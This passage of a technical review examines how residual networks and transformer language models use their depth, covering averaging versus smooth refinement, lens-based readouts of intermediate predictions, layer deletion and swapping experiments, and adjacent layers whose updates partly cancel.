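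The factor that multiplies each layer's update also matters. *Convergence and Implicit Regularization Properties of Gradient Descent for Deep Residual Networks* (2022) covers depths L from 8 to 1,024 and reports that a fixed factor of 1/√L is stable. With this factor, weights that start at a scale of 1/√L stay near it throughout training. Together, the factor and the weight scale make the updates shrink as about 1/L as depth grows.

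### Smooth on average

Random weights jump from layer to layer, so they seem to rule out an ODE limit. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, proves that they don't, provided the updates are small enough. In the networks Chizat studies, each layer averages the outputs of M units, such as neurons or attention heads, and scales the result by 1/L. Over a short run of layers the state hardly moves, so many independent units act on nearly the same input and their differences cancel. The limit is

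dh/ds = E[φ(h, Z(s))]

where φ is now the output of one unit, Z(s) is a random draw of that unit's weights at depth s, and E is the average over draws. After a fixed number of training steps, the distance between the network and this limit is at most of order

1/L + 1/√(LM)

The first term is the error of Euler's method. The second is a sampling error, like that of a poll with LM respondents, so adding layers reduces it just as adding units per layer does.

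In Chizat's small experiment, with ten training examples in ten dimensions, the curve 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM) fitted the measured distance well. At L = 100 layers with M = 1 unit each, the Euler error is 0.0015 and the sampling error is 0.022. Each layer adds a noisy estimate of the current velocity, so a network like this follows a smooth path only on average. It refines its answer while also averaging the noisy estimates across layers.

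The cancellation depends on the 1/L scale. The random parts of L independent updates of size 1/L add up to about 1/√L, which vanishes as the network gets deeper. If the updates have size 1/√L, this sum doesn't vanish, and a stochastic equation describes the untrained network. For scales in between, the limit is still an ODE, but training barely moves the weights and each block responds linearly to their changes. The evidence on which scale works best is mixed. Dherin and Munn got their best accuracy near 1/√L, while Chizat cites large-scale experiments by Dey and colleagues in which transformers performed best in the 1/L regime.

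### The steps language models take

Liu and colleagues asked which account of depth describes trained language models. They compare three, which they call compositional assembly, procedural assembly and ensemble averaging. The first two correspond to compositional computation and smooth refinement. Each should leave different traces:

| Account | States, layer by layer | What a deeper model adds | Neighbouring updates | Loss due to limited depth |
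|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional computation | Simple inputs stop changing early | New layers on top of the same early ones | No clear prediction | Depends on the data |
| Smooth refinement | Small, even steps | Finer steps along one path | Similar directions | Falls as 1/L³ after full training |
| Ensemble averaging | Small, even steps | More estimates, each with less weight | Weakly related directions | Falls as 1/L |

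Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, was run on two million tokens of web text to measure the angle between each state and the next. The first and last layers turned the state by nearly 90°. The layers between them each turned it by about 26° (0.45 radians) for almost every token. To check for exceptions, the tokens were clustered by their 24 angles. One small cluster, with 0.4% of the tokens, resembled an artificial trajectory that stops turning partway through. The tokens inspected from this cluster were the first ones in their documents. A first token has no earlier text to draw on, so these cases probably reflect the token's position rather than simple content.

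Across Pythia models of different sizes, the average angle in the middle layers fell roughly as 1/L. Qwen2.5 and OPT models behaved similarly, although in OPT the last few layers seemed to share a fixed operation that the other families perform in the last layer alone. Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers do not work compositionally on most tokens. Their measurements rule out one kind of composition, in which easy inputs finish early and deeper models add new levels on top. But a compositional network could also keep changing its state on every input, and a few tokens that need a long chain of steps would hardly affect the averages. Csordás and colleagues look for such chains directly by testing models on multi-step questions.

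The steps are also larger than "incremental" suggests. Turning a vector by 26° takes an update at least 43% as long as the vector. Approximations that assume tiny updates are therefore rough in a 24-layer network, even where every layer makes a similar step.

Liu and colleagues measured the angle between neighbouring updates to distinguish smooth refinement from averaging. The angle was large in most of the network, so the direction of one update was of little use in predicting the next. But nearly perpendicular updates can still share a component. Suppose each update in a network of L layers is (m + e)/L, where m is the same in every layer and e is an independent error three times as long. Neighbouring updates then have a cosine of 0.1, an angle of 84°. The sum of all the updates is m plus an error about 61% as long as m with 24 layers and 31% with 96. Chizat's networks can produce the same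 large angles while approaching a smooth curve, so the angles rule out a path that is smooth from one layer to the next but not one that is smooth on average.

### How fast the loss should fall

The two accounts also differ in how much extra layers should help. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly quadratic in the error of the final state, so how the loss falls with depth depends on how that error shrinks with depth.

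For smooth refinement, one Euler step of length 1/L misses the curve by about half the acceleration times 1/L². If the errors of the L steps are independent, they partly cancel, and their sum is about √L times a single error:

√L × 1/L² = L^(−3/2)

Squaring this gives a loss that falls as 1/L³. For averaging, each layer tries to supply the whole transformation, scaled down by L, and makes an error of order 1/L. If these errors are independent, their sum is about

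√L × 1/L = L^(−1/2)

and the loss falls as 1/L. Doubling the depth would halve the loss due to limited depth under averaging and cut it to an eighth under smooth refinement.

The cubic rate relies on the questionable assumption that the errors at different steps are independent. On a smooth curve the acceleration changes slowly, so the errors of neighbouring Euler steps should point in nearly the same direction. The total error would then be proportional to 1/L, and the loss to 1/L². Sander and colleagues give an example where this happens exactly, a velocity that changes at a constant rate. A trained network can do better, because it doesn't have to use the velocity at the start of each step. Only an experiment can show whether training makes the errors behave as if they were independent.

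Liu and colleagues ran an experiment with small residual networks that have no attention. A teacher network with 128 layers and random weights produced the targets, and student networks with 6 to 48 layers learned to reproduce them. Teacher and students had the same width, so any remaining error had to come from depth or training. In one version, every layer of the teacher used the same weights, so its state followed a smooth path. In the other, each layer had independent weights, and the state moved like a random walk.

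With the independent teacher, the students' loss fell as about 1/L in every setting. With the shared-weight teacher, the exponent on 1/L was close to 1 early in training and rose to 3 by the end, as the calculation with independent errors predicts. The researchers also built students whose blocks estimate the velocity at the midpoint of each step. This scheme is more accurate than Euler's, but it should help only if there is a smooth path to follow. With the shared-weight teacher, the exponent rose to about 4, short of the predicted 5, perhaps because the larger students hadn't finished training. With the independent teacher, the exponent stayed near 1.

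All the students in the main comparison had the same design and training method, so the difference came from the function they had to learn. This is the clearest evidence that smooth refinement depends on the data. A student can match a smooth teacher piece by piece, but a random walk has no velocity to match, so a student layer can at best approximate the average of the whole transformation. Liu and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction may be non-smooth in the same way, but they haven't tested this directly.

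### What the loss of real models suggests

To estimate the exponent for language models, Liu and colleagues used published losses from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted

Loss = c_m/m^a + c_L/L^b + c_D/D^d + Loss_0

where m is the width, D the number of training tokens and Loss_0 the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. The depth exponent b was 1.2 ± 0.3. The width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08 and the data exponent 0.30 ± 0.01. The fit used 203 models, after the researchers excluded the 40 with the highest losses, and its average error was 0.4%, with much the same error on held-out data.

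An exponent of 3 is six standard errors away from this estimate, so the fit counts strongly against fully trained smooth refinement. The exponent's exact value is less certain. Leaving the first and last layers out of the depth count gave 1.1 ± 0.2. Refitting on random resamples of the data gave an average of 1.01 with a spread of 0.02, which is fifteen times narrower than the original standard error, and the two can't both describe the uncertainty correctly. Depth also increases with width in these models, which makes their effects hard to separate. The formula assumes that depth contributes a separate power law, and it has no term that combines depth and width, such as Chizat's squared sampling error, 1/(LM).

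The way loss scales with model size offers a rough check. The number of parameters N grows as m²L, where m is width and L is depth. If the width and depth exponents are both 1, the best models have depth proportional to width, and the loss falls as N^(−1/3), close to the exponent of 0.34 reported in the Chinchilla study. If the depth exponent were 3, the loss would fall as N^(−0.43). But depth in the Chinchilla models grew only as about width to the power 0.67, which isn't the best shape for either depth exponent.

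A larger problem is that smooth refinement also predicts an exponent of 1 when training is unfinished. Before a student has learned the velocity accurately, each layer's error is of order 1/L, just as in averaging. In the experiment, this happened with the shared-weight teacher whenever its output distribution was sharply peaked, because peaked targets slowed training too much for the students to converge. Next-token distributions are often peaked too. Liu and colleagues set this case aside because they want to explain the loss that remains after training converges, but it's hard to know whether language models have converged.

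The argument for averaging therefore depends largely on the angles between updates, and the difference in angles between the two groups of students is only one of size. Students of the independent teacher had neighbouring updates close to 90° apart, as language models do. Students of the shared-weight teacher had smaller angles, but these were still far from zero, which Liu and colleagues attribute to limited training or to symmetries in the network. They acknowledge that they can't rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same exponent and similar hidden states. Training language models with the midpoint blocks would be a more direct test, since a more accurate step should change the depth exponent only if the models follow a smooth path.

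### Skipping and swapping layers

In an average, no single term matters much and the order of the terms doesn't matter at all. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested both properties by deleting single layers and swapping adjacent pairs at every depth in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They did not retrain the models, and they compared the predictions with those of the intact model. They report that models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy. That range evidently leaves out the first layer, since deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model and left predictions spread thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. The models tolerated both changes well in the middle layers, where swaps did less harm than deletions.

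Lad and colleagues take the mild effect of swaps as a sign that some of the layers' operations commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. Small updates are enough to explain this. If layer A acts before layer B, the state afterwards is approximately

h + F_A + F_B + F′_B F_A

and in the opposite order it is

h + F_A + F_B + F′_A F_B

The two differ only in the last term, which multiplies one update by the derivative of another. If the updates and their derivatives are both about 1/L in size, swapping two layers changes the state by about 1/L², while deleting one changes it by about 1/L. This is true both for averaging, where every layer estimates the same thing, and for smooth refinement, where deleting a layer removes one short step from a long path.

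Deleting a layer also causes harm unrelated to the lost computation. Lad and colleagues replaced the missing update with zero, which can shift the state away from what later layers normally receive. Belrose and colleagues found the same problem in the logit lens. Swapping two layers keeps both updates and so avoids most of this shift.

The researchers attribute the robustness partly to parallel paths, as Veit and colleagues did for image networks, and partly to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a missing one. If a network only averaged its layers' estimates, the remaining layers would keep making the same estimates after a deletion, whereas in a network that refines its answer, later layers would respond to the error and reduce it. Measuring how the later layers' updates change could therefore distinguish the two accounts, but the size of the damage can't, either here or in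 image networks. The experiments also don't show whether the network contains a chain of steps that lie far apart, because swapping neighbouring layers would leave those steps in order, and deleting one layer might not remove a step that several layers share.

### Groups of similar layers

Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may form functional groups, with many similar layers averaging their work inside each group and different groups doing different jobs in sequence. Adding depth would then enlarge the groups without adding steps to the computation, and the loss would still fall as 1/L.

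Lad and colleagues propose that the layers work in four stages. The first layers combine tokens into words and names, the next build features from the context, later ones turn these into candidate predictions, and the last suppress unlikely tokens. They found blocks of neighbouring layers with similar representations, which fits a division into groups. They caution that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may contain several stages, and that individual tokens may take different routes.

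Liu and colleagues looked for groups of layers in a single factual prediction by Pythia-12B, which completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name, which made the model fail, and then restored one intermediate state at a time to its original value. The correct answer returned when the restored state was at the name's tokens in a range of earlier layers, or at "downtown" in a range of later layers. This fits a first group that retrieves facts about the landmark and a second that selects the city.

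This result is weaker evidence for averaging within each group. The residual stream carries information forward until something overwrites it, so restoring the state at any of several consecutive layers could bring the answer back even if only one layer had computed it. Liu and colleagues instead cite fluctuations in the recovered probability within each group, which they interpret as a sign of noisy, redundant layers. They tried the sentence on six Pythia models, but only the largest gave "Seattle" enough probability for the test to work.

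## Do predictions improve steadily from layer to layer?

Prediction refinement and loss refinement are both claims about the answer researchers get when they decode the residual stream partway through the network, using the logit lens or the tuned lens. This answer can't be determined from the angles between states or the effects of deleting layers.

### The tuned lens curves

Belrose and colleagues tested their tuned lenses on models with up to 20 billion parameters, using 16.4 million tokens of held-out text. They report that the decoded predictions tend to converge smoothly to the final output, and that perplexity, the exponential of the average loss on the true next token, falls with each successive layer. The logit lens gave higher perplexities and was biased toward some tokens regardless of the text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average prediction differed from the model's own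 by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. The tuned lens had much less of this bias.

The fall in perplexity is better evidence of refinement than the fall in divergence from the final output. The divergence has to reach zero at the last layer, and like the errors that Greff and colleagues measured, it would tend to fall before then even if the updates were random. If the state starts near zero and L perpendicular updates of equal length are added to it, its cosine with the final state after l layers is √(l/L), which is already 0.71 at the halfway point. But there is no reason to expect random updates to lower perplexity, which is computed from the loss on the true token.

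*Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) found that, under the logit lens, GPT-2 XL tends to settle on its top-ranked token first, its second-ranked token at a later layer, and so on down the list. Transformers for images and speech show the same order, and so do even untrained models with random weights.

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether different layers encode predictions in the same way. They applied the affine map trained for one layer of Pythia 12B at another layer and measured how much the loss rose. This increase, the transfer penalty, was low overall, especially between nearby layers. It tended to be larger when the states at the two layers varied along different directions (its rank correlation with the similarity of the layers' covariance matrices was −0.78). From about the fifth layer on, two dimensions of the state vary far more than the rest, and maps trained on these later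 layers did worse on the earlier layers than maps trained on the earlier layers did on the later ones.

Low transfer penalties are consistent with feature re-estimation, because layers can hardly improve one another's estimates of a feature unless they represent it in roughly the same way. But a layer that did nothing would also have a penalty of zero, so the test shows only that neighbouring layers share an encoding. The perplexity curve is needed to show that the prediction improves.

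### Common words first

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) examined which tokens the lens reads out at each layer. They cut Wikipedia passages at random points and applied the tuned lenses that Belrose's team had released for GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer, but only about a third of the model's final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80% of these early guesses. When the first guess was a rare token, the model almost always replaced it.

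The paper calls this pattern "Guess-then-Refine", but a model can replace a guess without refining it. Suppose the first layer's output decodes to "the" and the last layer's to "Paris". The probability of "Paris" may have risen at every layer until it overtook "the", which would be prediction refinement. Or a single late layer may have written "Paris" into a state that contained no trace of it. Counting replacements can't distinguish these cases, because each adds one to the count.

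It's also unclear whether the model makes the first guess at all. Gupta and colleagues argue that early layers lack context, so the best available strategy is to guess from overall frequencies. But a tuned lens would produce the same guesses from a state with no information about the next token. It would have to give the same distribution q at every position, and its training minimises the average of D(p ‖ q), where p is the model's final distribution. The best q is therefore the average of p over all positions, in which frequent tokens have the highest probabilities. Looking only at the top guess exaggerates their role. If "the" has an average probability of 6% and no other token has more, the lens's top guess will be "the" at every position.

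Gupta and colleagues checked the lens for a bias towards frequent tokens and found that it gave them average probabilities similar to those at the final layer. They also trained their own lenses, and even when they cut the most frequent token's share of the training updates by a factor of 1,000, it still dominated the early guesses. A simple training imbalance is therefore unlikely to explain the result. But an uninformative state would also produce similar average probabilities, so the checks don't establish that the early layers promote these tokens. Riccio and Maturo (2026) point out in *The Depth of a Prediction* that the 2025 revision of the tuned lens paper describes the released lenses as severely undertrained. A better lens might extract more information from the first layer and predict common tokens less often.

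In an experiment that doesn't depend on a lens, Gupta and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam benchmark with options A to D. At one layer, they replaced the state at the position that produces the answer with the state from a prompt that asked whether a text was positive or negative. The model still answered with one of the four letters when they did this in the early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it after a transition near the middle of the network. So before the transition, later layers can still take the set of possible answers from the rest of the prompt, but after it, the state at the answer position determines that set.

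The transition came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked the valid options above all other tokens, which supports the lens's reading in this case. Narrowing the candidates and then choosing among them can reasonably be called refinement, since the second phase works on the result of the first. The choice was less orderly than the narrowing. On MMLU, the top-ranked option kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" ranked first on average until the last layer.

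The same paper argues that easier tokens need fewer layers. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, the first token of a three-token factual answer reached the top rank at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. In ordinary text, determiners such as "the" reached it at about layer 5, and nouns, verbs and adjectives at close to layer 20. The result for determiners is less convincing, because if the lens outputs "the" by default, "the" will seem to arrive early whenever it is correct. Gupta and colleagues found a similar ordering when they recorded the last time a token crossed into the top rank instead of the first. That measure excludes brief early appearances at the top rank, but it would still count a correct default guess as early.

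Riccio and Maturo found nearly the opposite when they compared words that were equally predictable at the final layer. In 60 of 80 combinations of model and text collection, the words whose predictions settled late were more often function words. Function words may therefore settle early in Gupta and colleagues' data mostly because they are easy to predict.

### How the answer reaches the readout

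A trained lens can also help locate the prediction within the state. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It writes each lens matrix as I + C_l, where I leaves the state unchanged and C_l is the correction for layer l. A singular value decomposition of C_l ranks directions in the state by how strongly the correction acts on them, and the top k span what the paper calls the predictive readout subspace. The mean cosine of the angles between two neighbouring layers' subspaces is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

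This similarity rose over the early layers, stayed high through the middle and fell towards the end. The paper divides the curve into three phases at its two bends. The table gives the average share of layers in each phase and how often each lens's top prediction matched the final output.

| Phase | Share of depth | Tuned lens match | Logit lens match | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding Multiplexing | 19.8% | 20% rising to 35% | about 1% | The state comes to hold several candidates |
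| Hoisting Overriding | 59.0% | rising to about 56% | 3–10% | One candidate gains on the others |
| Focal Convergence | 21.2% | rising further | rising to 30–50% | The winner moves into directions that the unembedding reads |

Deeper models mostly had a longer middle phase, while the other two phases kept roughly the same number of layers. This fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that extra depth enlarges groups of similar layers without adding new steps.

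The match rate of the tuned lens rose steadily with depth in all eight models, so the average improvement is well supported. The division into phases is less well supported. The method always places one boundary in each half of the network, so it would split any curve with a single hump into three parts. The directions that the lens corrects most strongly may not be the ones that carry the prediction, because information already in a form the unembedding can use needs no correction. The paper's account of what each phase does is based on correlations, without interventions on the models.

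The large gap between the two lenses in the middle phase suggests that the state holds much of the answer before the model's own readout can use it. The last layers could close this gap by moving existing content into the directions that the unembedding reads, as the toy network Q does, or by writing new content there.

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) tested these two possibilities on small 12-layer language models. Nine training runs differed only in their random seed, and Oskin analysed the five that produced a usable model. Between layers 8 and 11, the best-fitting rotation accounted for only 38% of the change in the state, and 64% of the resulting state was content that the rotation could not supply. The state also became 1.74 times as long, whereas a rotation preserves length. Oskin then split the final logit of the predicted token into the contributions of the individual updates.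 Almost all of it came from the last few MLPs, including about a third from the final one. Attention and the token embedding contributed almost nothing directly.

The final prediction also became readable late. Under the logit lens, it ranked first and stayed there from layer 9.2 onward on average, and at 39% of positions only from the last layer.

Oskin concludes that the network writes the answer fresh instead of carrying it to the readout. That describes the directions in which the answer appears, but the network may have computed the answer earlier. An MLP could detect an answer stored elsewhere in the state and copy it into the readable directions. The copy would count at least partly as new content, because copying leaves the original in place and so is not a rotation. Attention may also have gathered the information that the MLPs used. The results rule out Q's way of revealing a hidden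 answer, at least for these small models, but not hidden answers in general.

Oskin attributes the late arrival to attention, which averages information across positions. If that information lay in the directions that the unembedding reads, the predictions for different tokens would blur together. To test this, Oskin rotated the vectors that attention averages by 10° towards those directions. The loss rose 64 times as much as after a random rotation of the same size. Without averaging, when each position kept its own rotated vector, the two rotations raised the loss by almost the same amount. In these models, then, keeping intermediate results out of the directions that the logit lens reads protects the prediction.

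Training can make the logit lens curve look like refinement. Oskin added a penalty that pushed the decoded prediction at every layer towards the final one. As the penalty grew, accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 27% to 14%. A different penalty, on the angle between each layer's logits and the final ones, left performance nearly normal. In those models, the intermediate predictions pointed towards the final answer at every layer, but the MLPs added an average of 9,103 to the answer's logit while attention subtracted 8,113, so their contributions largely cancelled.

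### Correct answers that disappear

A prediction can also move towards a wrong answer after passing a right one. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found this in classification tasks where the prompt contained up to 40 worked examples. In some prompts every label was wrong in a consistent way, with each class given the name of another. The researchers decoded 11 models with the logit lens and averaged the results over 14 datasets. Accuracy tended to rise with depth when the labels were correct, but when they were wrong it followed a similar course through the early layers and then declined. In the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the two accuracy curves separated between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets.

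When the examples in the prompt had false labels, the full GPT-J model was right 37.4% of the time. Removing everything after layer 16 raised this to 47.7%. Removing only the attention heads in those layers raised it to 47.6%, while removing only the MLPs raised it to 38.0%. The late attention heads therefore caused most of the decline, and the researchers identified some that attend to the false labels in earlier examples and copy them. The effect was smaller in GPT-2 XL, where accuracy rose from 42.0% to 44.6%. In GPT-NeoX, the gain of 0.9 points was within the margin of error. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to find a similar decline in three models on which the logit lens works poorly.

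Whether the late layers make the prediction worse depends on whether we judge it against the true class or the likely next token. Every example in the prompt uses the swapped labels, so the swapped label is arguably the most likely continuation. The late layers may well move the prediction away from the true class while reducing the next-token loss, which the model was trained to minimize.

Counting letters removes this ambiguity. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter occurs in a word. The correct answers were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet linear classifiers trained on the state at the word's last token recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time at most layers, including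 when the model answered wrongly. In Qwen2.5-3B, the classifiers were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

Datta and colleagues then applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers and tracked the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct one. The final layer favoured the wrong answer by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. In Llama, nearly all of this came from the last MLP, while in Qwen the last attention layer contributed about as much as the last MLP. They conclude that these components suppress a correct answer that the model has already computed.

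These measurements don't fully support that conclusion. Since the sample contains only wrong answers, the gap must end up positive. It can also widen while the correct answer becomes more likely. For example, if the correct count rises from 1% to 30% and the wrong one from 2% to 60%, the gap grows from 1 point to 30. And a trained classifier can find the count in the state even if the count was never the model's top answer.

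An intervention gives more direct support. The researchers ran Qwen2.5-3B on a prompt with a changed word or letter, and set one component at a time to its value on the original prompt. Doing this for one attention head in the last layer lowered the model's preference for the original prompt's correct answer. That head seems to push the model away from the correct count, though its effect was modest.

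### What averages hide

Most of these results are averages over many predictions, and an average can improve steadily even when no single prediction does. In a network with ten layers and ten tokens to predict, the average probability of a correct prediction would rise by 0.1 per layer if every token's probability rose by 0.1 at every layer. The average would rise by the same amount if each token's probability jumped from 0 to 1 at a different layer.

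| Layers applied | Tokens that jump | Mean | Tokens that improve gradually | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ten at 0 | 0 | ten at 0 | 0 |
| 2 | two at 1, eight at 0 | 0.2 | ten at 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | five at 1, five at 0 | 0.5 | ten at 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | eight at 1, two at 0 | 0.8 | ten at 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | ten at 1 | 1 | ten at 1 | 1 |

The mean across tokens can form the same straight line whether each token's prediction improves gradually or jumps from wrong to right at a single layer. If predictions jump, the mean after l layers is the share of tokens that have jumped by then, so a smooth curve shows only that the jumps happen at different depths. The mean can also hide reversals, because it still rises if two tokens become right while a third becomes wrong.

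This problem affects the perplexity curves of Belrose and colleagues, the replacement rates and mean ranks of Gupta and colleagues, and the match rates in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*. It also affects the accuracy curves of Halawi and colleagues and the probability gaps of Datta and colleagues. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports similar curves for protein sequence models. As depth increases, divergence from the final output generally falls and agreement on the top prediction rises.

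Other measurements follow individual predictions. Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which the top guess for each example stopped changing, and compared it with the point in training at which Pythia 12B had learned that example. Examples learned later also tended to settle at deeper layers, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.66 on eleven tasks. Settling depth therefore differs between examples, as in the table's jumping case. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) uses a similar measure, the layer at which a token's whole distribution comes close enough to the final one, and treats late settling as a sign of greater reasoning effort.

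Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, used the logit lens to measure when the top guess settled for each token that six models generated. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and was above half in five of the six models. Yet in the two models for which Hu plots the mean divergence from the final output, including gpt-oss-20B, it fell gradually with depth. The mean alone therefore hides how late most of the top guesses changed. Llama's low figure may be a poor guide to ordinary text, because that model often repeated itself. One of its outputs contained only 45 distinct tokens in a run of 2,048.

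Settling layers record only whether the top guess matches the final one, so even a prediction that improves gradually will seem to jump at the layer where the final answer becomes the top guess. Only the probabilities of individual tokens can show whether the change was gradual. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) used the logit lens to track the probabilities of particular sentence completions through three small models. In Pythia-160M, each completion gained probability gradually, but the models differed considerably from one another.

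Riccio and Maturo provide the most extensive data of this kind. They used the tuned lens to compute the surprisal of 81,957 words at every layer of ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. Surprisal is the negative log probability of the word that actually occurs, so each word gets its own loss curve. They summarise the curve by its resolution depth:

D = Σ v_i |s_i − s_(i−1)| / Σ |s_i − s_(i−1)|

Here s_i is the surprisal after layer i, and v_i = (i − ½)/L is the relative depth of the step that leads to it. D is the average depth at which the surprisal changes, weighted by the size of each change. The median D was between 0.38 and 0.50, depending on the model. But for 60–89% of words, the surprisal completed 90% of its total change only in the last fifth of the network.

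These two figures don't fit the idea that the prediction for each word changes in a single jump. A word whose prediction jumped in the last fifth of the network would have a D of about 0.8 or more. Few words can have had a D that high, since the standard deviation of D was only 0.07 to 0.11 in the largest text collection. For most words, the prediction must have changed over a large part of the network.

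Predictions can change over many layers without improving steadily, however. D counts both rises and falls in surprisal, so a curve that goes up and down could have the same D as one that only falls. Some of the fluctuation could also come from the lens, if its errors differ from layer to layer. Dividing a word's net drop in surprisal by its total change would help distinguish steady improvement from fluctuation, because the ratio is 1 only if the surprisal never rises.

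## Do later layers undo what earlier layers wrote?

The surprisal of a word can rise as well as fall across a network's layers. This could happen if a later layer removes content that an earlier layer wrote into the residual stream. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, report that adjacent layers do this in most of the model families they examined, which seems hard to reconcile with the idea that every layer improves the network's answer.

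### Neighbouring updates that oppose each other

If each layer only added new content or strengthened what was there, the cosine similarity between two layers' updates should be zero or positive. Patrawala and colleagues averaged this similarity over about 100,000 tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, for every pair of layers. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the updates of adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, with values typically between −0.3 and −0.15. The similarity was most negative in the first two-thirds of the layers. Updates from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or positively related. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the negative similarity between adjacent layers, and Liu and colleagues found that neighbouring updates in Pythia were nearly perpendicular.

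Chance doesn't explain these values. The state of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, like that of the 110-layer image network, so the cosine between two random vectors would again be about 0.016 in size. Real updates concentrate in fewer directions, so the researchers also compared adjacent layers' updates on different tokens. The cosines between those updates had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, which puts −0.2 about six standard deviations below the mean.

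The reversal is only partial, however. If a is one layer's update and b the next layer's, the share of a that b cancels is

−(a·b) / ‖a‖² = −cos(a, b) × ‖b‖ / ‖a‖

If an earlier layer's update a and a later layer's update b have equal length and a cosine of −0.2, b cancels a fifth of a. The component of b that cancels part of a accounts for only 4% of b's squared length, and the rest of b is perpendicular to a.

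The opposition develops during pretraining. OLMo 7B had no consistent pattern 5% of the way through. Negative similarities appeared in the middle layers at 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, then spread and strengthened. Two OLMo 2 models followed the same course.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, may explain the exceptions. Phi-3 is based on Llama 2 but has dropout after its attention and MLP sublayers, much like GPT-2. Dropout could plausibly discourage a layer from writing content that the next layer must cancel, because it would sometimes remove the cancellation. But the model families differ in other ways, and the researchers didn't train the same model both with and without dropout.

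They also considered whether normalisation causes the opposition. Attention and the MLP read a rescaled copy of the state that doesn't preserve its length, so these sublayers might write too much, and the next layer would then remove the excess. But the opposition persists in Gemma 2, which also normalises what each sublayer writes and should therefore have a state of more predictable length. It also persists in OLMo 2, which normalises the sublayers' outputs instead of their inputs.

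### How the next layer responds

Two layers could write opposing vectors because both respond to something earlier. To test whether the next layer responds directly to a layer's update a, Patrawala and colleagues replaced a with (1 + α)a in the next layer's input, varying α from −1 to 1. The cosine between a and the next layer's update b changed almost linearly with α, so the next layer does respond to a itself. Doubling a made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and shrinking a weakened the opposition. When they removed a, some layers, mostly early ones, wrote in the same direction as the missing update.

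They then asked whether the next layer scales down all of a or only parts of it. For a small change Δ in its input, the next layer's update changes by about JΔ, where J is its matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. The sign of ΔᵀJΔ determines whether the layer opposes the change or reinforces it. This quantity depends only on the symmetric part of J:

J̄ = (J + Jᵀ) / 2

The eigenvectors of J̄ are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue measures the layer's response along it. If the eigenvalue is −1, the layer cancels the whole change along that direction; if it is 0, the layer leaves the change alone; and if it is 0.5, the layer increases the change by half.

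The researchers took 50 cases where the next layer opposed a and 50 where it didn't, and in each case examined the fifty eigenvectors along which a was largest. The eigenvalues formed two clusters in the opposing cases, near −1 and 0.5, and a single peak near 0 in the others. The next layer evidently treats different parts of a differently, although these fifty directions account for only about 15% of the variance of a.

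Patrawala and colleagues suggest a "propose-and-reject" account, in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next uses more of the context to remove the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might propose "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might remove the first two. The researchers say they did not explicitly test this.

The Jacobian can't separate rejecting content from moving it. In the toy network Q from the first section, the last layer moves the answer from the second coordinate to the first. Its update is (h2, −h2), so

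J = [[0, 1], [0, −1]]

and the eigenvalues of J̄ are −1.21 and 0.21. One direction looks corrected and the other reinforced, although Q has kept the whole answer.

The token counts give propose-and-reject some indirect support. In text written by Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers counted the adjacent layer pairs with a cosine below −0.1 at each token. Line breaks averaged 12.4 such pairs and "sustainability" 7.6. Counts were generally high for numbers, dates and punctuation, perhaps because their meaning depends more on context. The count was zero for the marker that opens a text, which has no earlier context. Counts also rose by about one pair per thousand tokens of added context.

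The evidence from dates is weaker than it looks from the counts. "Jul" occurred 100 times in 100 documents and scored exactly 14 each time. It probably came from a fixed header. If so, the 100 occurrences count as only one observation.

### Opposing updates can still lower the loss

Suppose we minimise the loss x²/2 by gradient descent, starting from x = 1. The gradient is x, so a step size of 1.5 gives an update of −1.5x:

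| Steps taken | x | Last update | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | 0.5 |
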